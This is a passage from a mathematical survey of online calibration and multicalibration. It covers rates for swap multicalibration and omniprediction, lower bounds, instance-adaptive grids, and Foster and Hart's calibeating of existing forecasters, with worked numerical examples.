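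Fishelson and colleagues proved the rate for probabilities. Luo, Senapati and Sharan (2025), in *Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, extended it to the actual announcements. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the announcements' ℓ2 calibration error is of order $T^{1/3}(\log T)^{-1/3}\log(T/\delta)$. Foster and Hart's forecast-hedging bound already gives the same rate for the expected error, so the advance is the high-probability guarantee, although Luo, Senapati and Sharan describe their result as the first bound below $\sqrt T$ for ordinary ℓ2 calibration.

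The number of quantities to forecast affects the rate much more than the number of covariates does. If each forecast consists of $k$ numbers, a grid of spacing $1/N$ has about $N^k$ values and needs one copy of the algorithm for each. Rounding still adds about $T/N^2$ to the error. Choosing $N=T^{1/(k+2)}$ balances this against the number of copies and gives an error of order $T^{k/(k+2)}$, which is $T^{1/2}$ for pairs of numbers and $T^{3/5}$ for triples. Fishelson and colleagues prove this rate for losses that are smooth and strongly convex, like the squared loss.

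They also study forecasters who must use a fixed grid, such as a newspaper that prints rain chances only in multiples of 5%. For a fair comparison, they restrict the replacement forecasts to the same grid. Rounding the general algorithm's forecasts to a grid with spacing $\varepsilon$ adds about $\varepsilon^2T$ to the regret, while treating the grid values as unrelated actions gives regret of about $\sqrt{T/\varepsilon}$. For multiples of 5% and a million rounds, these amounts are about 2,500 and 4,500.

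Their own algorithm replaces the squared loss between neighbouring grid values with a straight line. Randomised rounding has exactly this loss in expectation, so rounding no longer adds any loss. The new loss has no curvature between grid values, so gradient descent needs a step size that shrinks quickly at first and more slowly later. The bound is then of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon T}+\frac1\varepsilon\log T$, or about 500 in the example, ignoring constants.

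### Other comparator classes

The construction works for any regression algorithm that accepts late weights, and the copies may have different comparator classes. We can therefore use the aggregating algorithm for a finite list of $K$ functions with values between −1 and 1. The copy for $z_i$ competes with the rules $z_i+\eta f$, clipped to $[0,1]$, for each $f$ in the list and each $\eta$ in the same grid as before. There are about $2K\sqrt T$ such rules, so each copy's scaled regret is at most about $\frac12\ln(2K\sqrt T)$.

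With a thousand functions and a million rounds, each copy's regret is at most about 7.3, so for $N=41$ the pseudo ℓ2 swap multicalibration error is at most about 450. But each of the 42 copies has to keep weights for two million rules, so the linear case, with its closed-form updates, is more practical.

Richer classes have worse rates. Suppose the scaled regret of each copy grows like $G_i^{\kappa}$ for some $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. Because this function is concave, the copies' regrets sum to at most about $N^{1-\kappa}T^{\kappa}$. Balancing this with $T/N^2$ gives a pseudo swap regret of order

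$$T^{(1+\kappa)/(3-\kappa)} .$$

This would be $T^{1/2}$ for a class whose optimal regret is $T^{1/3}$, such as one with sequential entropy $\beta^{-1}$, if an algorithm achieves the optimal regret with late weights.

### The cost of each round

In every round, the forecaster gets predictions from $N+1$ copies of the regression algorithm, updates the copies, and solves for the stationary distribution. With the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster as the regression algorithm, the copies need about $Nd^2$ operations. Solving the linear equations for the stationary distribution by elimination takes on the order of $N^3$. With $d=5$ covariates and $N=24$, these are about 600 and 14,000 operations, so most of the computation goes to solving the equations, though both numbers are small for a computer.

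At the recommended grid size, $N^3$ equals $T/(d\log T)$, so the work per round grows almost in proportion to the length of the game. A game of a billion rounds takes about ten million operations per round. Each column of the matrix has at most two nonzero entries, so a solver designed for sparse matrices can reduce this work.

Garg and colleagues' version still has to solve these equations and get a prediction from every copy, but it updates only one copy per round. That saving could matter for neural networks, where an update typically takes longer than a prediction.

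## How good are these rates, and is squared-loss regret needed for them?

Omniprediction, as mentioned earlier, lets people with different losses share one stream of forecasts. Suppose one person pays the squared error and another pays the absolute error $|a-y|$ for choosing the number $a$. If both believe a 70% forecast of rain, the first should choose 0.7 and the second should choose 1. In general, a person with loss $\ell(a,y)$ responds to the forecast $v$ with

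$$k_\ell(v)=\arg\min_a\bigl[v\,\ell(a,1)+(1-v)\,\ell(a,0)\bigr].$$

This adjustment depends only on the forecast and the loss, so nobody has to retrain anything. Formally, for every loss $\ell$ in a large class, the regret

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(k_\ell(p_t),y_t)-\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell(f(x_t),y_t)$$

must be small compared with $T$. The usual class contains all losses that are convex in $a$ and have slope at most 1. In the swap version, where the loss and the rule may change with the forecast value, the error is the contextual swap regret if squared loss is the only loss in the class, because then $k_\ell(v)=v$.

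### Why multicalibration is enough

Let the labels be binary and the rules predict between 0 and 1. Suppose the forecasts are exactly calibrated within the level set of $v$ and the errors there are uncorrelated with $f$. Then $f$ has the same average, $m$, on the rounds with label 1 as on the rounds with label 0. Because the loss is convex, replacing the predictions of $f$ with $m$ does not raise the average loss on either kind of round. So $f$ does no better than the constant $m$, which does no better than $k_\ell(v)$, the best constant when a fraction $v$ of the labels are 1.

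When multicalibration is only approximate, the two averages of $f$ can differ. Replacing both with $m$ adds at most $2|\rho_v(f)|+2|\bar y(v)-v|$ to the error per round. The response $k_\ell(v)$ may also be slightly suboptimal for the observed frequency, which adds at most another $2|\bar y(v)-v|$. If the class contains the constant 1, summing these bounds over the level sets gives a swap omniprediction error of at most six times the ℓ1 swap multicalibration error, the same constant as in the theorem of Garg and colleagues.

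The loss must be convex here. Suppose half the labels are 1, and $f$ predicts 1/2 when the label is 1, and 0 or 1 equally often when it is 0. A forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, and its errors are uncorrelated with $f$. Now let the loss be $|a-\frac12|$ for label 1 and $\frac12-|a-\frac12|$ for label 0. Then $f$ has zero loss, while every constant response to the 50% forecast has an average loss of 1/4 per round.

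### The rates for linear rules

The previous section's $T^{1/3}$ bound on the ℓ2 error improves on several other bounds. The table omits logarithmic factors and dependence on the number of covariates. Garg and colleagues proved the 2023 bounds, and Luo and colleagues proved the 2025 bounds.

| Quantity | 2023 | 2025 | Per round at $T=10^6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 swap multicalibration | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/3}$ | 0.03 → 0.0001 |
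| ℓ1 swap multicalibration | $T^{7/8}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 0.18 → 0.01 |
| Swap omniprediction | $T^{7/8}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 0.18 → 0.01 |
| Contextual swap regret | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{3/5}$ | 0.03 → 0.004 |

One run of the 2025 algorithm does not achieve all four bounds, because contextual swap regret needs a coarser grid. On the grid that suits multicalibration, the bound on contextual swap regret is $T^{2/3}$. The comparators for omniprediction must predict between 0 and 1, so Luo and colleagues use the rules $(1+\theta\cdot x)/2$ with $\|\theta\|\le1$.

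The last column ignores constants, which matter a lot here. With five covariates and Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth copies, the explicit bound on the expected ℓ1 error was 0.09 per round after a million rounds. Multiplying by six gives a bound of 0.55 for swap omniprediction, which is a weak guarantee for a loss between 0 and 1. After a billion rounds, the same calculation gives about 0.06.

### Sample sizes for random data

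If the data are independent draws from one distribution, an online algorithm can also produce a predictor for new cases. Luo and colleagues run their forecaster once through $T$ samples and save the predictor it uses in each round. For new cases, they use one of these predictors, chosen at random. This is called an *online-to-batch conversion*.

The conversion works only if the saved predictors do about as well on new data as they did online. Luo and colleagues show that the forecaster's own total loss changes by at most about $T/N+\sqrt{NT}$, up to logarithms, for every choice of losses at once. With $N=T^{1/3}$ this is of order $T^{2/3}$, the same as the online error. An average error of $T^{-1/3}$ falls below $\varepsilon$ once $T$ exceeds $\varepsilon^{-3}$, and the other online bounds convert in a similar way:

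| Error to bring below $\varepsilon$ | Samples, earlier bound | Samples, 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| Swap agnostic error (squared loss) | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ |
| ℓ2 swap multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2.5}$ |
| ℓ1 swap multicalibration | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | $\varepsilon^{-5}$ |
| Swap omniprediction | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |

The *swap agnostic error* is the counterpart of contextual swap regret for random data. ℓ1 swap multicalibration, which implies swap omniprediction, has the larger bound because of the method of proof. Luo and colleagues convert the omniprediction error directly, but they bound the ℓ1 error through the ℓ2 error, which then has to be below $\varepsilon^2$.

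### Why swap omniprediction cannot reach √T

For a single convex loss, regret of order $\sqrt T$ is the standard benchmark. Garg and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee this rate for swap omniprediction, regardless of running time. Their proof uses Mingda Qiao and Gregory Valiant's lower bound on ℓ1 calibration error.

To see the connection, suppose someone can buy up to one share at price $c$, and a share pays $y$, which is 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise. Buying $a$ shares gives a loss of $a(c-y)$, which is linear in $a$ and therefore convex. If the forecast $v$ is just above $c$, this person buys a whole share. If it rains on only a fraction $\bar y(v) < c$ of the days with forecast $v$, buying nothing would have saved $c-\bar y(v)$ per day. As $c$ approaches $v$, this saving approaches the calibration gap, $v-\bar y(v)$. If the forecast is too low and the price is just above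 it, the person buys nothing, when buying a whole share would have reduced the loss by nearly the calibration gap per day.

Swap omniprediction allows a different price for each forecast value, so its error is at least the full ℓ1 calibration error if the class contains the constants 0 and 1. Qiao and Valiant's adaptive adversary forces the calibration error to be at least of order $T^{0.528}$. According to *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), later work raised the exponent to 0.54389, and the best upper bound for calibration is $T^{2/3-\varepsilon}$ for some extremely small $\varepsilon>0$.

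### A matching lower bound for multicalibration

The same 2026 paper proves that ℓ1 multicalibration is strictly harder than calibration. It measures error over *groups*, which are functions $g(x,v)$ between 0 and 1 that may depend on the forecast as well as the covariate:

$$\max_g\sum_v\Bigl|\sum_{t:\,p_t=v}g(x_t,v)\,(v-y_t)\Bigr| .$$

There is a constant $c>0$ such that, for all sufficiently large $T$, every forecaster, randomised or not, has an expected error of at least $cT^{2/3}$ on one fixed set of three groups.

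In the hard sequence, the covariate $x_t$ cycles through the points between 1/4 and 3/4 on a grid of spacing about $T^{-1/3}$, and the label is 1 with probability $x_t$. The forecaster therefore knows the true probability in every round. The first group contains the rounds in which its forecast is too high by at least $\eta$, a small multiple of $T^{-1/3}$. The second group contains the rounds in which its forecast is too low by at least $\eta$, and the third contains the rest.

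If the forecaster's predictions differ from the true probabilities by $\eta$ or more in at least a quarter of the rounds, on average, its expected error on the first or second group is at least $\eta T/8$. Otherwise its predictions are mostly within $\eta$ of the true probabilities, and chance alone makes its error on the third group large. After a million rounds, each of the 51 grid points has come up about 19,600 times. The number of ones at a point typically differs from its expected value by about 54, so even a forecaster that always predicts the true probability has a total error of about 2,700.

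Ordinary calibration lets a forecaster who knows that the probability is 40% announce 41% to offset past bad luck in the 41% bin. Such tricks are how calibration error can fall below $T^{2/3}$, and the first two groups penalise them.

Groups that depend only on the covariate cannot detect these deviations directly. The paper's second theorem uses about $\log^3T$ such groups and still gives a lower bound of $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The labels are now $x_t+\frac14$ or $x_t-\frac14$ with equal probability. The groups come from *Walsh functions*, patterns of plus and minus signs on the grid. For any forecast $v$, a combination of these patterns with small total weight approximates the sign of $v-x$ at every grid point. If the errors on all the groups are small, the total absolute distance between the forecasts and the true means must also be small. This forces the forecaster to use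 many different values, and the paper proves that the forecaster cannot cancel the noise by choosing how to assign rounds to bins.

This result requires the number of groups to grow with $T$. If there are $k$ groups, and membership in each is either 0 or 1 and depends only on the covariate, the forecaster can run a separate calibration algorithm for each of the $2^k$ combinations of memberships. It knows the combination before it predicts, so for fixed $k$ the rate is the same as for calibration. The paper leaves open what happens when the number of groups grows more slowly than $\log^3T$.

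The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns a lower bound of $T^{2/3}$ on the ℓ1 error into one of $T^{1/3}$ on the ℓ2 error. Both lower bounds also apply to linear rules if the number of covariates may grow like $\log^3T$, because each group can then be a covariate. In that case, the bounds of Luo and colleagues for multicalibration have the best possible exponents. This argument does not rule out a better rate when the number of covariates is fixed.

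### Ordinary omniprediction reaches √T

The calibration barrier no longer applies if the loss and the competing rule stay the same for all forecast values. Garg and colleagues showed this with a slow algorithm for finite classes of rules that predict 0 or 1. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) extended the result to much larger classes of rules and losses.

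Their argument compares the real labels with simulated ones that equal 1 with probability $p_t$. Write $\Delta\ell(a)=\ell(a,1)-\ell(a,0)$. For any actions $a_t$, the real total loss minus the expected simulated loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta\ell(a_t)\,(y_t-p_t).$$

On the simulated labels, $k_\ell(p_t)$ is the best action in every round, so no rule can beat it. The omniprediction error is therefore small if this sum is close to zero both for $a_t=f(x_t)$ and for $a_t=k_\ell(p_t)$.

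The first condition is multiaccuracy for the transformed rules $\Delta\ell(f(x))$. Okoroafor and colleagues call the second *proper calibration*. Since $\Delta\ell(k_\ell(p))$ never increases with $p$, it is a mixture of step functions. It is therefore enough to keep

$$\Bigl|\sum_{t=1}^{T}\operatorname{sgn}(\theta-p_t)\,(y_t-p_t)\Bigr|$$

small for every threshold $\theta$. This is a much weaker demand than ℓ1 calibration, which adds up the absolute gaps of all bins. If it rains too often on the 40% days and too seldom on the 41% days, the two gaps offset each other at every threshold except those between 40% and 41%.

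The forecaster keeps a weight for each of these conditions and raises it when the condition is violated. It then applies forecast-hedging by randomising between two neighbouring forecasts at which the weighted sum of the conditions changes sign. For finite classes of rules and losses, its regret is of order $\sqrt{T\ln(|\mathcal F||\mathcal L|T)}$, where $\mathcal L$ is the set of losses. This is close to the best possible for a single loss. For random data, about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ samples are enough.

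The method also handles nonconvex losses. In the earlier nonconvex example, $\Delta\ell(f(x))$ is −1/2 when the label is 1 and 1/2 when it is 0, so multiaccuracy for the transformed rule excludes the 50% forecaster.

However, the forecaster needs a more demanding subroutine than multicalibration does. For infinite classes and convex losses, the subroutine must be able to learn the functions $\max(0,f(x)-\theta)$, rather than only the functions in $\mathcal F$. The guarantee also no longer covers each forecast value separately. This is a drawback for someone who needs events forecast at 40% to happen about 40% of the time, but not for someone who wants to compete with a single rule for a known loss.

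### Multicalibration without squared loss

The regression route requires regret that grows only logarithmically, which for linear rules comes from the curvature of squared loss. Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, obtain the same $T^{1/3}$ rate without it. Their subroutine is an *online agnostic learner*. In each round it sees $x_t$, outputs a number $q_t$ between −1 and 1, and then sees a number $\kappa_t$ in the same range. After $n$ rounds it guarantees, for every $f$ in $\mathcal F$, that

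$$\sum_{t=1}^{n}\kappa_t\bigl(f(x_t)-q_t\bigr)\le R(n).$$

The learner only has to find functions that correlate with $\kappa_t$, so its objective is linear. Regret $R(n)$ of order $\sqrt n$ is enough, and ordinary gradient descent achieves this for linear functions. The forecaster runs two copies of the learner for each grid value, one for positive correlations and one for negative, and uses their outputs to test its errors at that value.

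A regret of $\sqrt n$ is enough because the ℓ2 error squares the average correlation. If the forecaster announces a value $n$ times, this regret limits the average correlation to about $1/\sqrt n$. Squaring this and multiplying by $n$ gives a constant, so the $N$ values together contribute about $N$ to the error. The grid contributes about $T/N^2$. These are the same two terms as before, up to logarithms, so the best $N$ is again near $T^{1/3}$.

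A squared-loss oracle with regret $\sqrt n$ would give a rate of only $T^{3/5}$, by the formula in the previous section. The difference matters for rich classes, where no regression algorithm has logarithmic regret. Hu, Luo and colleagues cover every class with bounded *sequential Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well its functions can match random signs when an adversary chooses the covariates.

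Their algorithm also forecasts quantities other than averages. A property of a distribution is *elicitable* if it minimises the expected value of some loss. The mean minimises squared loss, and the median minimises absolute loss. Georgy Noarov and Aaron Roth showed in 2023 that multicalibration is possible exactly for elicitable properties. The variance is not elicitable. Suppose two covariates are equally common, and the label is always 1 for one and always 0 for the other. The true variance is 0 for each, so a correct forecast is 0 for both, but the labels that share this forecast have a variance of 1/4.

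For other properties, an *identification function* replaces the forecast error $y-v$. Its expected value is zero exactly when the forecast is right. Hu, Luo and colleagues assume that this function changes smoothly with the forecast. For the median, this assumption can fail unless the labels have a smooth distribution. In *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026) remove the assumption in the setting without covariates by measuring calibration as swap regret. They guarantee regret of order $\sqrt T\ln T$ for any sequence of convex losses with slope at most 1, and show that no method can improve on order $\sqrt T$ for median calibration, even when the labels are fair coin tosses.

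This does not contradict the lower bound for swap omniprediction. In the setting of Hu, Schneider and Wu, each round has a single loss, which the adversary reveals after the forecast, whereas in swap omniprediction the loss for each forecast value can be chosen at the end to exploit whatever gap has appeared.

A third approach, in *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration* (Ghuge, Muthukumar and Singla, 2025), bounds the ℓ1 error directly. This error is a sum of absolute values, which equals the largest sum obtainable by giving each bin a plus or minus sign. The forecaster therefore plays against an opponent who learns both the signs and the group. One version lists every group and achieves a rate of $T^{2/3}$. For linear functions it has to list a cover, and its running time is of order $(B\sqrt T)^d$ when the absolute values of the coefficients sum to at most $B$. With $B=1$,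 five covariates and a million rounds, that is about $10^{15}$ operations.

The second version instead calls an offline optimiser once per round to find the group and signs with the largest past error. Offline optimisation is generally easier than online learning, but the rate worsens to $T^{3/4}$. The groups must take only the values 0 and 1, and the forecaster must either know in advance which covariates can occur or have a small set of covariates that distinguishes any two groups.

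| Subroutine | Classes covered | ℓ1 error | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared-loss regression, unweighted (2023) | Learnable online, closed under affine maps | $T^{7/8}$ | Swap |
| Squared-loss regression, weighted (2025) | Linear rules | $T^{2/3}$ | Swap |
| Online agnostic learner (2025) | Bounded sequential Rademacher complexity | $T^{2/3}$ | Swap |
| Listing all groups (2025) | Finite, or with a finite cover | $T^{2/3}$ | Ordinary |
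| Offline optimiser (2025) | 0/1 groups, restricted covariates | $T^{3/4}$ | Ordinary |

Multicalibration at the best known rate therefore does not require a squared-loss regret bound, and the agnostic learner achieves that rate for more classes. Regression remains useful when squared error itself matters. By the converse argument for calibrated forecasts, a bound of $T^{2/3}$ on the ℓ1 error implies a contextual swap regret of the same order, while regression gives a smaller bound of $T^{3/5}$ for linear rules.

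### Faster rates on easy sequences

All these bounds hold even for the worst sequence, and most sequences are easier. But a forecaster restricted to a fixed grid may not do better on them. Suppose every label is a toss of the same coin, whose bias lies midway between two grid points. Then every forecast is off by at least half the grid spacing. On a grid of spacing 0.01, this adds up to an error of about 5,000 over a million rounds.

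Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, let the grid grow as needed. Their algorithm starts with the single interval $[0,1]$ and always forecasts the midpoint of some current interval. It splits an interval of width $w$ in half once the total probability of choosing it reaches

$$\frac{\ln(eT|\mathcal G|)}{w^2},$$

where $|\mathcal G|$ is the number of groups, including the group of all rounds. After $n$ uses, an interval contributes a rounding error of about $nw$ and a learning error of about $\sqrt{n\ln(eT|\mathcal G|)}$. The threshold is the point at which the two are equal, so the algorithm refines an interval only when rounding has become the larger problem. Over a million rounds without groups, an interval of width 1/32 splits after about 15,000 uses.

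When the data are stationary, forecasts far from the true mean soon show a detectable bias, so the algorithm stops using them and refines only the intervals near the mean. Without groups, the expected label may also change. If it stays constant on each of $J$ stretches, the ℓ1 calibration error is of order $\sqrt{JT}$, up to logarithms. For a million rounds, this is about 1,000 with one stretch, 2,000 with four, and 10,000 with 100. The last figure equals the worst-case rate of $T^{2/3}$. A second bound applies when the expected label keeps drifting but stays close to some value $c$. If its distances from $c$ sum to $C$, the error is of order $\sqrt T+(TC)^{1/3}$.

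With groups, the expected label may even change every round, provided that a simple function of the covariate predicts it. This function should take few values, and the groups must be able to express its thresholds. By contrast, the expected label takes about $T^{1/3}$ different values on the hard sequences used in the lower bounds. The algorithm requires no advance information about which case holds, and its $T^{2/3}$ guarantee remains valid when the data are hard. But it works only for a finite list of groups, because it maintains weights for each one.

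### Forecasting several numbers at once

For forecasts of $k$ numbers, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the earlier ℓ2 calibration bound of $T^{k/(k+2)}$ into a bound of $T^{(k+1)/(k+2)}$ on the ℓ1 error. Probabilities for a home win, a draw and an away win have two free numbers, so their ℓ1 rate is $T^{3/4}$, compared with $T^{2/3}$ for a single number. Ignoring constants, the bound on the average error falls below 0.1 after about 1,000 rounds for one number, 10,000 for two and $10^{12}$ for ten.

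## How can regret bounds correct an existing forecaster?

The algorithms so far build calibrated forecasts from covariates. Often a forecaster already exists, such as a weather service or a trained classifier, and its forecasts are informative but miscalibrated. If it rained on only 40% of the days when a service announced 70%, we could replace each 70% with 40%, but only after the last day, when the 40% is known. Correcting every forecast value this way would remove the whole calibration error and leave only the refinement term.

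Foster and Hart showed that a forecaster can achieve almost the same reduction online. They call this *calibeating*, because the new forecasts beat the old ones by the old ones' calibration error. Let $q_t$ be the old forecast for round $t$, which the new forecaster sees before announcing $p_t$. Group the rounds by the old forecast, so that $n(v)$ is the number of rounds with $q_t=v$ and $\bar y(v)$ is the frequency of ones among them. Calibeating requires that

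$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t-y_t)^2\le\sum_{t=1}^{T}(q_t-y_t)^2-\sum_v n(v)\bigl(v-\bar y(v)\bigr)^2+\text{a term that grows more slowly than }T .$$

This must hold for every sequence of old forecasts and labels, even if one adversary chooses both. The first two terms on the right add up to the old forecaster's refinement term, so the new forecaster must do nearly as well as the best relabelling of the old forecasts chosen in hindsight.

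### Replacing each forecast with a past frequency

A simple rule can correct an existing forecaster. When the old forecaster predicts a 70% chance of rain, the new one predicts the frequency of rain on the earlier days when the old one predicted 70%. On the first such day, it predicts 1/2.

Suppose the old forecaster gets the weather backwards. It rains on three of the four days with a 20% forecast, and on one of the four days with an 80% forecast:

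| Day | Old forecast | New forecast | Rain | Old loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 80% | 50% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 20% | 100% | 1 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0% | 1 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 5 | 20% | 100% | 0 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 6 | 80% | 50% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 20% | 67% | 1 | 0.64 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 80% | 33% | 0 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

The old forecaster's total loss is 3.92, of which 2.42 is calibration error and 1.50 is refinement. The new forecaster's total loss is 2.97, which is 1.47 more than the refinement term because it has to learn the frequencies as it goes.

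The rule uses the old forecasts only to group together days with the same forecast, so the values 20% and 80% don't matter. Foster and Hart point out that a label such as "a red day" could replace the old forecast. Any method that sorts the rounds into a limited number of bins works.

### The online variance identity

To bound the cost of learning, consider a single bin with labels $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and let $\bar x_i$ be the average of the first $i$ of them. Foster and Hart's proof uses the identity

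$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x_n)^2=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(1-\frac1i\Bigr)(x_i-\bar x_{i-1})^2 .$$

The left side is the loss of the best constant, which uses the final average. The squares on the right are the losses of the simple rule, which uses the average so far.

For the proof, let $S_n$ be the left side and see how much the $n$-th label adds to it. Shifting all the labels by a constant changes nothing, so we can assume that $\bar x_{n-1}=0$. Then $\bar x_n=x_n/n$. Since $S_n=\sum_i x_i^2-n\bar x_n^2$, the increase is

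$$S_n-S_{n-1}=x_n^2-\frac{x_n^2}n=\Bigl(1-\frac1n\Bigr)(x_n-\bar x_{n-1})^2 .$$

Adding up these increases gives the identity.

In each bin, the simple rule's loss therefore exceeds that of the best constant by exactly

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1i(x_i-\bar x_{i-1})^2\le\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1i\le\ln n+1 .$$

If the old forecaster uses $m$ different values, the total excess over the refinement term is largest when it uses them equally often. It is then at most

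$$m\Bigl(\ln\frac Tm+1\Bigr).$$

Foster and Hart divide by the number of rounds and use the slightly looser bound $m(\ln T+1)/T$.

For a service that announces multiples of 10%, $m=11$, so the bound over 10,000 days is about 86. If its forecasts are typically 10 percentage points off, its calibration error is about 100, so the correction is guaranteed to help. The correction may also help when the calibration error is below about 86, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

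### When forecasts rarely repeat

The guarantee weakens as the old forecaster uses more distinct values. If it never repeats a value, its refinement term is zero and the new forecaster has no past frequencies to use. In Foster and Hart's example, each value appears twice, first on a dry day and then on a rainy one. The refinement term is 1/4 per day, but the simple rule loses at least 1/2 per day.

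We can fix this by rounding the old forecasts to a grid before sorting the rounds. Rounding merges bins, which may raise the refinement term, but the rounded forecasts can still contain a lot of information. For example, the forecaster who predicts the running average loses about $T/4$ on the earlier sequence, in which the labels change from 0 to 1 halfway through.

Rounding its forecasts to the nearest 10% and applying the simple rule reduces the total loss from $T/4$ to about $T/40$. The running average starts to rise once the labels change, and it passes 5% after about $0.026\,T$ further rounds. Until then, the old forecasts stay in the 0% bin with all the earlier zeros, and the new forecaster loses about $T/40$. After that, the old forecasts move through the bins for 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%, which contain only ones. The new forecaster loses 1/4 on its first visit to each of these bins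 and nothing afterwards.

### The best possible excess

A small change to the rule divides its error bound by four. Suppose the current bin has $k$ earlier rounds, of which $s$ had label 1. Instead of $s/k$, announce

$$\frac{s+\frac12}{k+1} .$$

Foster and Hart prove that the total excess is then at most $\frac m4(\ln\frac Tm+1)$. In the eight-day example, the new forecaster's loss falls from 2.97 to 2.35.

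This smoothed rule is the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster with $a=0$, run on the labels minus 1/2, with a separate covariate for each bin that is 1 in that bin's rounds and 0 elsewhere. With these covariates, the linear rules are exactly the relabellings of the old forecasts. Azoury and Warmuth (2001), in *Relative Loss Bounds for On-line Density Estimation with the Exponential Family*, likewise distinguish their "forward algorithm", which divides by $k+1$, from one that predicts the ordinary running average, which divides by $k$.

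No method can improve on the leading term, $\frac m4\ln\frac Tm$. Foster and Hart prove this with an adversary who gives each bin its own coin with a random bias near 1/2. The proof of the lower bound for linear rules is similar.

### Calibeating is the same problem as regret minimisation

The smoothed rule competes with the best constant in each bin. Chen and colleagues show that any algorithm that competes with constants can replace it. Suppose such an algorithm's regret after $n$ rounds is at most $\alpha(n)$, where $\alpha$ is concave, as the usual bounds are. We run a separate copy for each value of the old forecast, and in each round we use and update only the copy for the current value.

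The refinement term is the sum of the best constants' losses in the individual bins, so the new forecaster's excess is the sum of the copies' regrets. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\sum_v\alpha(n(v))\le m\,\alpha\Bigl(\frac Tm\Bigr).$$

Unlike in the construction for multicalibration, the old forecast determines the bin before the new forecaster predicts, so the new forecaster needs no stationary distribution and can be deterministic.

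Chen and colleagues also prove the reverse. Let $\beta(n)$ be the smallest worst-case regret that any algorithm can guarantee over $n$ rounds. By the minimax theorem, there is a random way of choosing $n$ labels on which every forecaster has an expected regret of at least $\beta(n)$, up to an arbitrarily small amount. The adversary divides the rounds equally among the $m$ old forecast values, and draws a separate sequence of this kind for each. What happens in one bin tells the forecaster nothing about another, so its expected excess is at least

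$$m\,\beta\Bigl(\Bigl\lfloor\frac Tm\Bigr\rfloor\Bigr).$$

For squared loss, both bounds are of order $m\log(T/m)$. For bounded proper losses in general, the best possible rate with two outcomes is of order $\sqrt{mT}$.

### Several forecasters at once

With $N$ old forecasters, the new forecaster's squared loss should be nearly as low as the refinement term of each old one. Foster and Hart call this *multi-calibeating*. Their simplest method groups rounds by the combination of all $N$ forecasts and announces the outcome frequency from past rounds with the current combination.

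Sorting days by several forecasters' predictions together can extract information that no single forecaster has. Suppose two forecasters each predict a 40% or 60% chance of rain, it rains exactly when they agree, and all four combinations are equally common. Each forecaster's refinement term is 1/4 per day, because it rains on half the days in each of its bins. Sorting by both forecasts gives four bins in which the outcome never varies, so the refinement term is zero.

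The number of bins is a problem because five forecasters with 11 values each have 161,051 possible combinations, most of which never recur in a game of 10,000 rounds.

Foster and Hart avoid this by turning the bin averages into covariates. First correct each old forecaster separately. Then subtract 1/2 from the $N$ corrected forecasts and from the labels, and pass them to the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster. The linear rule with coefficient 1 on the $n$-th covariate and 0 on the others reproduces the $n$-th corrected forecast. By the bound for linear rules, the combined forecaster's loss exceeds that of every corrected forecaster by at most

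$$a+\frac N4\ln\Bigl(1+\frac T{4a}\Bigr).$$

Together with the cost of correcting a single forecaster, the excess is of order $(N+m)\log T$, or $(N+m)(\log T)/T$ per round.

For labels and covariates between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, the logarithmic term becomes $N\gamma^2\ln(1+\gamma^2T/a)$. Foster and Hart's printed formula, which they take from Azoury and Warmuth, has $\gamma$ in place of $\gamma^2$. The two formulas agree for $\gamma=1$, and the printed one is looser but still correct for $\gamma=1/2$. For $\gamma>1$ the square is necessary, because squared errors scale with the square of the labels.

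The benchmark is the best single corrected forecaster, not the best linear combination, so linear regression is unnecessary. Chen and colleagues instead treat the corrected forecasters as $N$ experts and use the aggregating algorithm, which adds only $(\ln N)/2$ to the regret bound.

The next table compares four methods for 20 forecasters with 11 values each over 10,000 rounds. The last three methods correct each forecaster with the smoothed rule, and the regression uses $a=1$. The second method, also Foster and Hart's, averages the corrected forecasts, giving more weight to those that the combined forecaster has fallen further behind.

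| Method | Order of the excess | Bound in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Bins for all combinations | $m^N\log T$ | none below $T$ |
| Weights based on shortfalls | $\sqrt{NT}+m\log T$ | 469 |
| Linear regression | $(N+m)\log T$ | 62 |
| Aggregating algorithm | $\log N+m\log T$ | 23 |

The last rate is optimal for squared loss. If all the old forecasters agree, the problem reduces to correcting one of them, for which the optimal rate is $m\log(T/m)$. A forecaster's refinement term never exceeds its loss, so competing with the refinement terms is at least as hard as the ordinary problem of competing with $N$ experts, for which the optimal rate is $\log N$.

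### Other proper losses

Every proper loss, or proper scoring rule, splits into refinement and calibration, so calibeating can be defined for all of them. Foster and Hart show in *Proper Calibeating* that calibeating under squared loss does not guarantee calibeating under other proper losses. Calibration does carry over to any bounded proper loss, because the calibration error per round under that loss is at most a constant times the square root of the ℓ2 error per round.

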